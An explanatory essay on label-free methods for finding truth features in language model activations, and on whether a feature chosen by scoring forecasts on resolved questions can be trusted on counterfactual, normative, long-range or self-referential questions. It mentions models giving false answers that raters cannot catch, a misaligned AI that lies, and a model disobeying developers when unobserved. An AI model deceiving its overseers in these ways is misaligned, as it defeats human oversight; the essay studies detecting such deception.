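# Whether a truth feature chosen on questions that resolve can be trusted on questions that never do

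## Choosing among truth-like features by waiting for outcomes

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. As it processes a sentence, each of its layers computes activations, a long vector of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). These vectors carry information about the text, such as its language and tone, and often about whether the sentence is true. Researchers want to read this truth information directly from the activations because a model's written answers are unreliable. A model that imitates human writing will reproduce common misconceptions, and one trained on rewards from human raters may learn to give false answers that the raters cannot catch.

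Researchers usually look for truth features with a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation vector and returns a number between 0 and 1. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the standard method. The researcher runs statements with known truth values through the model, takes the final token's activation vector at some layer, and fits the probe to separate the true statements from the false. Most probes are linear, which means they pick out one direction in the space of activations and measure how far along it a vector lies.

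That recipe needs labels, and people can label only what they can check. Label-free methods instead search a model's activations for a truth-like feature, a quantity that separates statements roughly as truth would, without using information about which statements are true. A model may have several such features. One might track what the model itself computes to be true, and another what people would say. One way to choose between them is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait for the outcomes, and keep the feature that best matches them. This doesn't establish whether that feature can be trusted on questions that no event will settle, which are often the questions people most want answered.

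### One statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known label-free method, Contrast-Consistent Search. It exploits a fact about truth that holds whatever the subject: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Take "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green", a pair that Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, use to explain the method. The researcher runs both sentences through the model and records an activation vector for each. From every affirmative vector in the dataset the researcher then subtracts the average affirmative vector, and does the same on the negative side. Without this step the easiest difference to find would be the word "not". A linear probe turns the two vectors into two numbers, p⁺ for the statement and p⁻ for the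 negation, which are supposed to be the probabilities that each sentence is true. Training adjusts the probe so that the sum of two penalties, averaged over many pairs, is as small as possible:

- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence: the square of whichever is smaller, p⁺ or p⁻

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Grass is green" and 0.2 to "Grass is not green". The probabilities nearly add up to one, so the consistency penalty is 0.01, and the confidence penalty is 0.04. If the probe gives 0.9 to both, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.81. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything is consistent but useless, and the confidence term is meant to rule it out by adding a penalty of 0.25 per pair. The ideal probe gives 1 to one statement in each pair and 0 to the other.

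It could also give 0 and 1, and the penalties would again be zero. The method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used labels to supply that single bit, taking whichever reading was more accurate. They also sketched a way to find it from the logic of conjunctions. Later work often does something similar with AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn true item scores above a randomly drawn false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

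The results prompted a small body of follow-up work. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the label-free probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, while the label-free probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This suggests that the probe detects information the model's output doesn't reflect. However, Burns and colleagues noted that starting with correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt and had little to do with the model imitating errors.

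The method depends less on the logic of negation than its name suggests. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on activations from Llama-2-7b with one of the method's two penalties removed. On five datasets where the full method does well, the confidence penalty alone still gave between 81% and 100% accuracy, while the consistency penalty alone gave between 60% and 70%. They attribute this to geometry, because a probe can be confident only along a direction in which the vectors spread out widely. The confidence penalty therefore pulls the search towards whatever varies most in the data, which is truth when the pairs differ mainly in truth.

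### Why several features pass the test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that the penalties cannot single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a probe outputs h for the statement and 1 − h for its negation. The two outputs always add to one, so the consistency penalty is zero, and one of them is always 0, so the confidence penalty is zero as well. The probe scores perfectly even though its outputs don't depend on whether the statement is true. A second theorem shows that for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with the same total penalty.

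These are existence proofs. They leave open whether a linear probe can express such a property, or whether training would ever arrive at it, and Farquhar and colleagues turned to experiments for that. With film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, they ended each prompt with one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy on whether the review was favourable fell to chance, and a substantial share of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by banana and shed. When the prompt instead reported what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes tracked Alice. (They may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched, as Farquhar and colleagues concede.)

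A subtler experiment bears most directly on choosing by outcomes. Its prompt showed Alice sorting short texts by topic. She was generally correct, but she always mislabeled texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes then made the same errors on companies while doing well on everything else. Testing these probes only on texts about animals and films would not have revealed the problem.

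Newer methods still have this problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of techniques on sorting fact-checked political statements by accuracy. Most sorted the statements better by political leaning than by accuracy, and political leaning is the more prominent feature in the model. No technique they tried handled such distractions reliably. A different label-free method, which searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, has a related limit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this method failed when the "better" poems were defined as those that mention the sun, a preference that no pretrained model would be expected to represent as quality.

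Direct evidence also indicates that current models carry more than one signal that might be taken for belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar in which the direction that predicts whether an answer is right is almost at right angles to the direction behind the model's stated confidence. It also cites an experiment in which one model's assertion during a collaborative dialogue shifted another model's internal representation of whether a proposition was true.

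### The few remaining bits

Collin Burns anticipated much of this in December 2022, in an informal companion to the paper. Burns granted that a future model would probably represent "what a human would say" alongside its own belief, and that the search might find the wrong one. But Burns conjectured that a model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. A modified search could list them all by finding one, then repeatedly looking for another that also scores well and is uncorrelated with those already found. Burns argued, from what helps a network predict text, that one of them would be the model's own belief. Choosing it from the list would take one bit of information if there were two candidates and three bits if there were eight. Burns imagined needing between one and three bits at this stage, and thought that even ten, or 1,024 candidates, would probably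 make little difference.

Burns wanted to supply those bits without labels too. If the two candidates are human opinion and the model's belief, he would ask questions so hard that only a superhuman model could answer them. The human-opinion feature should stay near 50%, since people would not know the answers, while the belief feature should be confident. It is harder to rule out a candidate that tracks what a misaligned AI would say. Burns had a rough idea that deliberate lying leaves traces in the internal states, so the questions on which the two candidates disagree should be easier to predict from the internal states of the simulated liar than from those of the honest one.

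Farquhar and colleagues rejected the first step. They expect a network to have many truth-like features, because representing the beliefs of political groups, different cultures, superstitious people and various famous people helps it predict internet text. A long list of candidates is a nuisance, but a list without the right feature is worse, because selecting among the candidates can't then find it.

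Later outcomes can also supply the bits needed to choose among truth-like features. Each candidate feature assigns probabilities to events that happen after the model's training data ends. The researcher waits for the outcomes, then computes each candidate's Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. If one candidate gives 0.8 to an interest-rate cut and another gives 0.4, and the cut happens, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.36. One event is weak evidence, but over several hundred events the scores separate if the candidates disagree often enough, and the researcher keeps the candidate with the lowest score. This method is attractive because no human rater decides what counts as correct. A feature that tracks popular opinion scores worse than a rival on events where popular opinion is wrong and the rival is right.

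Burns's confidence test uses the questions that people cannot answer, but it relies on an assumption about how each candidate should behave on them. Choosing by outcomes requires no such assumption, but the outcomes come from other questions.

Labels of this kind are plentiful. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a whole model, which is more ambitious than using them to pick one probe. The training rewarded Qwen3-32B according to the outcomes of 5,120 questions about events after its knowledge cutoff. The model's Brier score on 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Finding enough outcomes is therefore less of a problem than the fact that only certain kinds of question have them.

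### Which questions resolve

A question resolves when its answer becomes known well enough to serve as a trusted label. The people with the longest experience of writing such questions run forecasting tournaments, which score participants' probabilities against real events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the best-known tournament, said in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that its questions "have to be rigorously resolvable, which means they have to be micro". Organisers therefore ask about smaller matters than they would like. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance: short-run questions resolve quickly but have a debatable bearing on the risks at issue, while the questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve.

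Automation has made the selection easy to see, because someone has to write down the criteria. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents draft questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents screen them. The system keeps a question only if the screeners rate both its quality and its freedom from ambiguity as "great", and answer "very certainly yes" when asked whether another agent could resolve it automatically. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 (about one in nine) remained after screening and the removal of duplicates. The paper's list of desirable qualities puts "timely resolution" in the first rank and relevance to decisions in the second.

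The remaining questions include whether reported measles cases in the United States will reach 2,000 by the end of 2025 and whether coal will supply at least 16.00% of American electricity in October. Every question had to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025, so the horizon, the time between a forecast and the event it concerns, was at most a few months. In the dataset of Turtel and colleagues, horizons range from days to several weeks, and the pipeline discards any example it cannot resolve with high confidence.

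The one-in-nine figure does not measure the share of people's questions that can't be resolved. Some drafts failed because they were dull or repeated, and the drafting agents' instructions required a date, so the vaguest questions were never drafted. Even some near-term events leave no usable record. Bosse and colleagues found that their agents struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened, such as the addition of five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list.

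Resolved questions are therefore a filtered sample, weighted towards events that are close in time, public and easy to count. How much this matters depends on whether the chosen feature is domain-general or domain-specific. A domain-general direction separates true from false across many subjects, so a narrow sample would be enough to identify it. A domain-specific direction works in one subject and fails in others, like the probes that went wrong only on companies, but it would look just as good on a sample drawn from that one subject. The open issue is transfer, meaning how a feature fitted or chosen on one kind of question performs on another.

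### Five kinds of unresolvable question

The filter leaves out questions that will never get a trusted answer, or will not get one in time to be useful. They fall into at least five kinds, which differ in whether a correct answer exists.

Long-range questions are the simplest case. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) asks how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. As with the measles question, the answer is a count that somebody will eventually be able to make, but it will come too late to help anyone choose a probe now.

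Counterfactual questions have no such date. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had not been president. Conservatives tended to answer yes and liberals no, so consistently that the question could have served as an item on a scale of political ideology. If there are facts about what would have happened, this question has an answer, but nobody can observe it. Claims about the effects of a policy have the same problem, and asking for one forecast with the policy and another without it does not solve it. Karger and colleagues point out that a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still expect more COVID-19 deaths if there is a mask mandate than if there isn't, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high.

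In 2015, Tetlock put the human version of the transfer problem to an audience. In his example, before the invasion of Iraq, some forecasters predict what will follow if it goes ahead, and others predict what will follow if it does not. He asked whether we should trust those in the first group who foresee the sectarian conflict more about what would have happened without an invasion. Tetlock thought, in effect, that the inference was "not meaningless". The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that it depends on how similar the two questions are, because knowing what Washington will do is a different expertise from knowing how Iraqis will respond.

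Theoretical questions differ in whether they can be settled. A proof can settle a mathematical conjecture at any time, though the answer comes late and without warning. An experiment could in principle settle some versions of the idea that parallel universes exist, although Tetlock once listed a conclusive demonstration of them among events so improbable that the audience would laugh. Other versions may agree with their rivals about every possible observation, in which case no observation could settle them.

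It is less clear that normative questions, such as whether the government should tax wealth more heavily, have answers. Canavan and colleagues mixed political claims with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and counted a method as successful if it was confident about the mathematics and gave the political claims middling scores. On that view, the right feature does not classify normative claims as either true or false. A moral realist, who thinks there are facts about what governments ought to do, would want the feature to track those facts, but would still have no event to check it against.

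Questions about an AI's own aims may be of several types at once. One example is whether a model would disobey its developers if it were sure nobody would notice. This question resolves to the extent that we can observe the model's behaviour in a particular test, but it is counterfactual when it concerns a situation that never arises. There may also be no single set of aims to ask about. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws on a proposal by Marks and others that a language model is always selecting whichever persona best suits the context. If that is correct, the question has no definite answer until someone specifies the context, and perhaps the persona. Burns's two most worrying candidates, the model's own belief and what a misaligned system would say, are also most likely to differ on this kind of question. They are more likely to agree on a factual question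 about measles, because a misaligned system that wanted people to trust it would have good reason to answer accurately.

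## What success on resolved questions implies about the rest

A label-free search returns several candidate truth features. The researcher keeps the one with the lowest error on the resolved questions, then reads its answers to the unresolvable ones. This assumes that the most accurate candidate on the resolved questions is also the most accurate on the unresolvable ones. Even if it is, that only makes it better than the other candidates, and the best of four poor candidates could still be wrong about a third of the unresolvable questions.

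Accuracy on U also presupposes that the questions have right answers. If normative questions have none, no candidate is the most accurate on them.

### A tie that outcomes cannot break

An invented example shows how the inference can fail. A search returns a candidate feature, and the researcher considers three possibilities. T tracks truth on every question. S tracks truth on near-term, countable matters and conventional opinion on everything else. H tracks what people would say on every question. Before any outcomes are known, the researcher assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

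Suppose that T and S would each favour the actual outcome on 90% of the questions in R, and H on 75%. The researcher waits for 100 independent outcomes, and the candidate gets 90 of them right. That record is about 1,400 times as probable under T as under H, so the probability of H falls from 0.3 to about 0.0003. But T and S give the same answers on every question in R, so each outcome multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays at 5 to 2. The probability of T therefore rises from 0.5 to about 5/7, or 0.71, and would stay at about 0.71 even after a million outcomes.

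The rise from 0.5 to 0.71 is useful because it comes from ruling out a feature that only tracks popular belief. The remaining 0.29 cannot be gained. If the search had returned T and S as separate candidates, the same problem would appear as a tie on R, with any difference between their scores due to chance.

Training on human text could easily produce a feature like S, even though S may look contrived. Writers can look up last year's measles cases, so text about them is mostly right, but text about whether the Soviet Union would have survived without Reagan mostly reflects the writer's politics. A feature that tracks what a well-informed author would write therefore comes close to S.

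*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes a more general version of this point. Test sets need settled, unambiguous claims, and on such claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein list claims that no good test set could include, such as that humans have free will and that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. They had already found a small case of the problem in probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements without negations. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. They could see the drop because anyone can label "Paris is not the capital of France", but a drop of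 the same size on U would go unnoticed because its questions never resolve.

One training procedure can return many predictors that have equally strong test scores but behave very differently in use. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place as treatment. A classifier that looks for the drain does well on that dataset but worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

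### What it would take for accuracy to carry over

Learning theorists study the same inference under the name of domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from labelled examples in one domain and has to work in another that has few labels or none. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on its error in the second domain. Written for R and U, it holds with high probability for every probe f in some chosen class, such as all linear probes on one layer:

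error of f on U ≤ error of f on R + ½d + sampling term + λ

Error here means the share of yes-or-no answers that f gets wrong, so the researcher has to round each candidate's probabilities to yes or no. Squared errors, as in the Brier score, need a different version. Outcomes help estimate only the first term on the right.

For any two probes in the class, we can compare how often they disagree with each other on R and on U. The second term, ½d, is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. It requires no labels, because it compares probes only with one another. If T and S agree on all of R and disagree on 30% of U, then ½d is at least 0.3, and S could be wrong on 30% of U while scoring perfectly on R.

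For linear probes, ½d is probably close to its maximum of 1. Questions in R tend to contain dates and thresholds, and many in U contain "should" or "would have", so some linear probe can probably tell the two sets apart. A probe that outputs yes for everything in U and no for everything in R would never disagree on R with a probe that always outputs no, and would always disagree with it on U. ½d would then be 1, and the bound would permit any error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, observe that bounds of this type are usually vacuous in practice.

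The sampling term accounts for the error in estimating d from a finite number of unlabelled questions. It shrinks with more questions and grows with the flexibility of the class. For linear probes on activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size, and 10,000 questions from each set, the term is above 11. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here too.

The assumption of a unified truth feature enters through the last term, λ, which is the combined error on R and U of the single probe that does best on both together. λ is small if one direction separates true from false on both measles counts and counterfactual history, because a probe that reads this direction makes few errors on either set. It is large if the model encodes truth along different directions in different subjects, because any single probe then fails on some of them. It is also large if one direction serves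 both sets but the end that means "true" switches between them, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as a different encoding.

Outcomes aren't enough to measure λ, because part of it is an error rate on U. In ordinary applications, people have other reasons to think λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues point out, for example, that a spam filter trained on one group's email should transfer to a new user if users generally agree on what spam is. Whether λ is small for truth inside a language model is an empirical question, which researchers study by training probes on one subject and testing them on another.

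The guarantee requires that some probe works on both sets, which makes λ small, and that no two probes disagree much more on U than on R. A small λ isn't enough because it is close to zero whenever T exists and a linear probe can read it, and the researcher may still have picked S.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift can't replace either of the other two conditions. Covariate shift is the assumption that the mix of inputs differs between two domains but the rule connecting inputs to labels does not. It holds for R and U if truth is the same property in both. In the paper's simplest construction, the labelled examples are the odd-numbered points on a line, all labelled 0, and the unlabelled examples are the even-numbered points between them. One possible rule labels every even-numbered point 1, and another labels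 them all 0. Both rules fit all the data the learner receives, including the unlabelled examples, so the learner can't tell which is correct, and an answer that does well under one does badly under the other. Any learning algorithm will therefore have an error rate of 50% or more at least half the time under at least one of the two rules. T and S are related in the same way, except that they may agree on some statements in U.

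Rosenfeld and Garg agree that bounding error in a new domain is impossible without assumptions, but they think this worst case is a poor guide to practice because nobody chooses the true labels to defeat a particular classifier. If someone did, classifiers would get everything wrong in new settings, and they don't. They propose giving more weight to simple rules among those that fit the labelled data. This is a good answer to the example of odd and even points. There, the second rule labels everything 0, while the only reason to consider the first, which makes the labels alternate, is that it creates a problem. The proposal is a weaker answer to S, because the way people write gives us an independent reason to expect S. Simplicity would favour T only if general truth is simpler to read from activations than a mixture of fact and convention.

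### Measuring disagreement without labels

We can measure how often two candidates disagree on U, even though we can't measure either one's error rate there. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 30% of U, their error rates add up to at least 30%, and the worse candidate is wrong on at least 15%.

The same reasoning can be reassuring. Suppose a researcher picks S by mistake, and S disagrees with T on 2% of U. The mistake then lowers accuracy on U by at most two percentage points. If outcomes didn't separate the surviving candidates but those candidates all agree on U, it doesn't matter there which one the researcher picks.

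U contains several kinds of question, so the researcher should measure the disagreement rate separately for each. Suppose the surviving candidates disagree on 3% of long-range counts and 35% of counterfactuals. The researcher can use any of them on the long-range counts, but the answers on counterfactuals depend heavily on which candidate is used, and R may not have settled that choice. The disagreement rate is also useful on normative questions, even if neither answer is an error, because it shows how much the output depends on the choice of feature.

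The candidates can agree and still be wrong. If a search missed T and returned two versions of conventional opinion, they would agree on almost everything in U, and both would be wrong wherever conventional opinion is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues worried that any list of truth-like features may leave out the right one.

Rosenfeld and Garg devised a method that searches for a rival classifier. A classifier's error in a new domain equals its error in the old one plus the change in how often it disagrees with the truth. That change is unknown, so they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the old domain and disagree with it on the new one. If disagreement with the truth rises no more than disagreement with the critic, then adding the critic's rise to the old error gives a ceiling on the new error. In experiments with 11 image datasets, the ceiling held in 99% of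 cases for networks with ordinary training. Four existing methods, which estimate the error without aiming for a ceiling, gave estimates at or above the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. But the ceiling was on average 15 percentage points away from the true error, compared with 7 to 11 for the existing methods.

Applied to truth probes, the method would probably give a ceiling too high to be useful. In thousands of dimensions, a linear critic could match the chosen candidate on a few hundred outcomes and still contradict it on most of U. A more informative critic would also have to treat statements and their negations consistently on both sets, as the candidates do. If training produced one, the researcher would have found something like S that the original search had missed. Not finding one would be weaker evidence, because the search might have been poor. *On the Bayes Inconsistency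 of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the ceiling's accuracy depends on how well the critic's training finds the largest divergence.

### Labels that are missing because of the question

Statisticians have good corrections for missing labels. If someone deletes half of the outcomes at random, a researcher can still use the other half to rank the candidates correctly, apart from some added noise. If one-year questions resolve only a tenth as often as one-month questions, the researcher can count each resolved one-year question ten times.

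Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this kind of reweighting with a correction for a target population whose mix of cases differs from the source. On records from intensive-care units, their estimates followed the true error in the target population more closely than methods that handle only one of the two problems. Their proof relies on four conditions:

- among cases with the same visible features, whether a label exists has nothing to do with what it would be;
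- the relation between features and outcomes is the same in both populations;
- every kind of case has some chance of getting a label;
- no kind of case is vastly more common in the target than in the source.

The correction divides by each case's chance of having a label. That chance is zero for unresolvable questions, so they have no defined weight. The first condition might still hold, since a question's wording usually reveals its kind, but the third fails. A bank that lends to very few risky applicants can still learn something about the rest by giving extra weight to the few who borrow. No question about what would have happened without Reagan has ever resolved, so there are no resolved cases of that kind to weight.

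Labels can also be missing because of the answer, which distorts R itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) discuss a dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024, which could include questions like "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?". This question can't resolve to no until 2036, so it would be in the dataset only if the answer was yes. They found that early resolution gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset and at least 10% in another. A candidate that predicts dramatic events soon would get undeserved credit on these questions.

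Statisticians call such labels missing not at random, and the usual remedies fail for them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) simulates the problem with housing data by making expensive houses two, five or ten times more likely than others to have a recorded price. None of the estimators it tests remains valid, including those that use a model's predictions to make up for the missing labels. For forecasting, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date. This removes the bias, but also most of the long-range questions in R.

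R is narrow in other ways. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of the benchmark ForecastBench in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions come from a single database of armed conflicts and follow a few templates. Outcomes also depend on one another, since one presidential election can settle dozens of political questions. A hundred such questions may amount to far fewer than the hundred independent tests in the T, S and H example, so ruling out H would take more questions than that example suggests.

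Doctors sometimes treat patients in ways that prevent anyone from ever observing whether they would have recovered. These cases closely parallel U. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, applies standard accuracy measures to patients whose outcomes are certain, and compares predictions for the uncertain ones with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Using experts' guesses is reasonable when clinicians know a good deal about their patients, but it could lead to the wrong choice between T and S. S follows conventional opinion on U, so the guesses would favour S over T wherever the experts share a conventional mistake.

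### Choosing from a short list

An optimist can answer that most of these results concern fitting a classifier, while the proposal is only to choose one. A new linear probe fitted to R has thousands of adjustable numbers, and training will tune them to any regularity that helps on R, including ones that don't hold elsewhere. Choosing among four candidates found in advance uses only two bits of information from R. S can be chosen only if the model already computes something like S and the search has found it.

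As a point about statistics this is correct. Lee and colleagues derive how many labels are enough to find the best of N candidates with probability at least 1 − δ, when the best beats the runner-up by a margin Δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

With three candidates, a margin of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 960 labels. With 1,024 candidates, it comes to about 2,100. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of N, which supports Burns's view that having ten bits left to determine would be little worse than having one or two.

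A short list also protects against errors in the labels. Models that are more accurate in a familiar domain are usually more accurate in a new one too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that this relation can reverse when some training labels are wrong and the data contain misleading cues. But in an experiment with satellite images, the usual relation held when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. Forecasting outcomes also contain errors, and Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. A fixed candidate can't memorise these errors, so at worst they make the comparison between candidates less precise.

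But the labels in the formula have to come from the target set, which here is U, and Δ is the margin on that set. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background both label all the available photographs correctly. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them, but no number of further photographs of cows on grass would be. In their experiments on data of this kind, choosing between candidates with four labels from the target set worked better than two methods that used 128 such labels to retrain a model. Outcomes are like the photographs of cows on grass, because they label only questions in R, where the margin between T and S is zero. Since the formula divides by the square of the margin, no number of outcomes would be enough to choose between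 T and S.

The short list similarly improves the Ben-David bound, with the same limit. If the class contains only the candidates, d depends on a few pairs, which the researcher can compare directly, and the huge sampling term shrinks. λ is then the combined error of the best candidate on the list, which is small only if a candidate is close to T.

The optimist can also argue that the label-free search needs no outcomes, so the researcher can run it over U as well as R. Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody has to know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd to check that a model's answers about it are consistent. A direction that works on measles counts but gives 0.9 to both "The government should tax wealth more heavily" and its negation would fail this wider search. So would one that gives 0.5 to everything outside R. The search would remove many domain-specific directions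 before any outcome was known. Experiments that combine labels with consistency requirements show how much such requirements help in practice.

But S would pass. Conventional opinion about the wealth tax might give 0.9 to the statement and 0.1 to its negation, which is as consistent as the truth would be. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the consistency and confidence penalties, and their proof applies equally to U and R.

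Stricter logical tests could catch some versions of S. Suppose one person accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A, and a third accepts only B. Two of the three accept A and two accept B, but only one accepts "A and B". A feature that tracked majority opinion would therefore be inconsistent, and a search that included conjunctions could reject it. The search would still keep a feature that tracked one coherent school of thought, because that feature would be consistent.

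The optimist's second argument therefore changes the odds between T and S before any outcomes arrive. If searching over U cut the probability of S from 0.2 to 0.05 and left T at 0.5, the probability of T would be about 0.91 once outcomes had eliminated H. To reach 0.95, T would have to start 19 times as probable as S. Outcomes on R can't determine those odds, which depend on whether training gives a language model one general representation of truth or several local ones.

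## Arguments for one representation of truth and for many

Outcomes cannot separate T, which tracks truth on every question, from S, which follows conventional opinion wherever nobody can check. For T to exist, the model has to work out answers to unresolvable questions that go beyond recording what people say about them. It also has to store those answers in the same form as its answers about measles counts, or a probe that reads the measles answers will miss them. A model could meet either condition without the other.

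### Reasons to expect a single feature

Burns's case for a truth feature starts from the fact that training rewards good predictions. In 2022 Burns argued roughly as follows:

- If the statements in a passage have been true so far, the next one will probably be true too.
- A model that can tell whether those statements are true therefore predicts the rest of the passage better.
- Training strengthens features that improve prediction.
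- So a capable enough model will represent whether a statement is true.

Burns compared truth to sentiment, which models represent because knowing that a review is favourable helps to predict its next words. Some critics object that a system that only predicts sequences can't know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but people track truth in some areas as a by-product.

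The argument is narrower than it seems. People wrote most of the training text, so a passage can usually be reliable only about things people know. A model could predict such text just as well with a feature for what a well-informed person would say. Burns guessed that the only truth-like features in the models of 2022 were of roughly that kind.

Burns added a thought experiment about later models. A prompt lists very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, which no human knows but the model can work out. Since every answer so far is correct, a good predictor would predict that the next one is correct too. To do that, it has to represent correctness on questions where human opinion is no guide. Burns estimated a probability of about 75% to 80% that future models will represent truth in this way. Most of that probability was for a weaker version of the claim, in which researchers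 may first have to adjust the prompt or the training.

Nobody can write this prompt for unresolvable questions, because nobody has the correct answers. A researcher could write one using questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model would then have to infer, from an author's success with interest rates, that the same author is right about what would have happened to the Soviet Union without Reagan. Axelrod's objection to Tetlock applies, since the two questions call for different expertise. A good predictor might attribute ordinary opinions about Reagan to someone who forecasts interest rates well, and the feature it used would then behave like S.

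Another reason to expect one feature is that it would take less capacity than many, although this is an inference and not an experimental finding. The words "and", "not" and "if" work the same way in every subject, so a network that stores truth in one form has to learn only once how to combine two claims with "and". If it stored truth in a different form for each of five subjects, it would have to handle 25 ordered pairs of subjects.

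However, this advantage matters only for combinations that occur often in text, and few sentences join measles counts to the ethics of taxation. The network could also represent the truth of each clause in a local form, and convert the results to a shared form only when a sentence combines them. Consistent with this, Herrmann and Levinstein mention Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes worked better at later layers as sentences combined more clauses. If networks work this way, whether researchers find one truth feature or several may depend on the layer they examine.

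The argument from inferential links applies directly to unresolvable questions, because their answers are logically connected to claims people can check. A theory, together with some background assumptions, entails checkable predictions. A model with consistent internal verdicts can't be confident of the theory and the assumptions while rejecting the prediction. Training that corrects its verdicts on checkable matters should therefore also correct its verdicts on theories. Counterfactuals have similar links. For example, a causal model of how measles spreads can predict this year's cases and also imply how many there would have been with fewer vaccinations.

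Probability theory shows how strong these links are. If a theory entails a prediction on its own, the theory can't be more probable than the prediction, so if new evidence lowers the prediction's probability to 0.2, the theory's must be 0.2 or lower. The link is weaker when the theory needs background assumptions to entail the prediction, because the probability that the prediction is false can then be as large as the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If the theory and two assumptions each have a probability of 0.9, the prediction must have a probability of at least 0.7, but with nine such assumptions it could have any probability.

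The links also leave many answers open. Two causal models can fit the same case counts but imply different outcomes had fewer people been vaccinated. A claim about what the government ought to do entails no case count without a further premise that connects the two. The links also correct a language model's verdicts only if the model draws the inferences, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect language models, like people, to be coherent only to some degree.

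### Uniformity and its degrees

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. It should be accurate where the model ought to be right, it should be coherent, and the model should use it to produce its output. It should also be uniform, meaning that the same representation, decoded in the same way, should work across subjects. Their examples range from the locations of cities to the personal qualities that predict job performance. A representation that worked for comparing numbers but not for locating cities would not be uniform.

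They treat uniformity as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a single direction at a single layer represents truth for every sentence. At the other, no consistent direction exists even within a narrow subject. They expect real models to fall in between, and cite weak evidence that even affirmative and negated statements about cities have different truth directions.

Their reason for requiring uniformity is practical. A uniform representation lets researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects that they didn't use to find it, so a representation that works on more subjects is more useful. A model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. How uniform a representation looks also depends on the available tools. If researchers learned where a model stores whether each kind of sentence is true, they could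 read from the right place each time, and their method could work across many subjects. The representation would then count as highly uniform even though no single direction worked for all of them.

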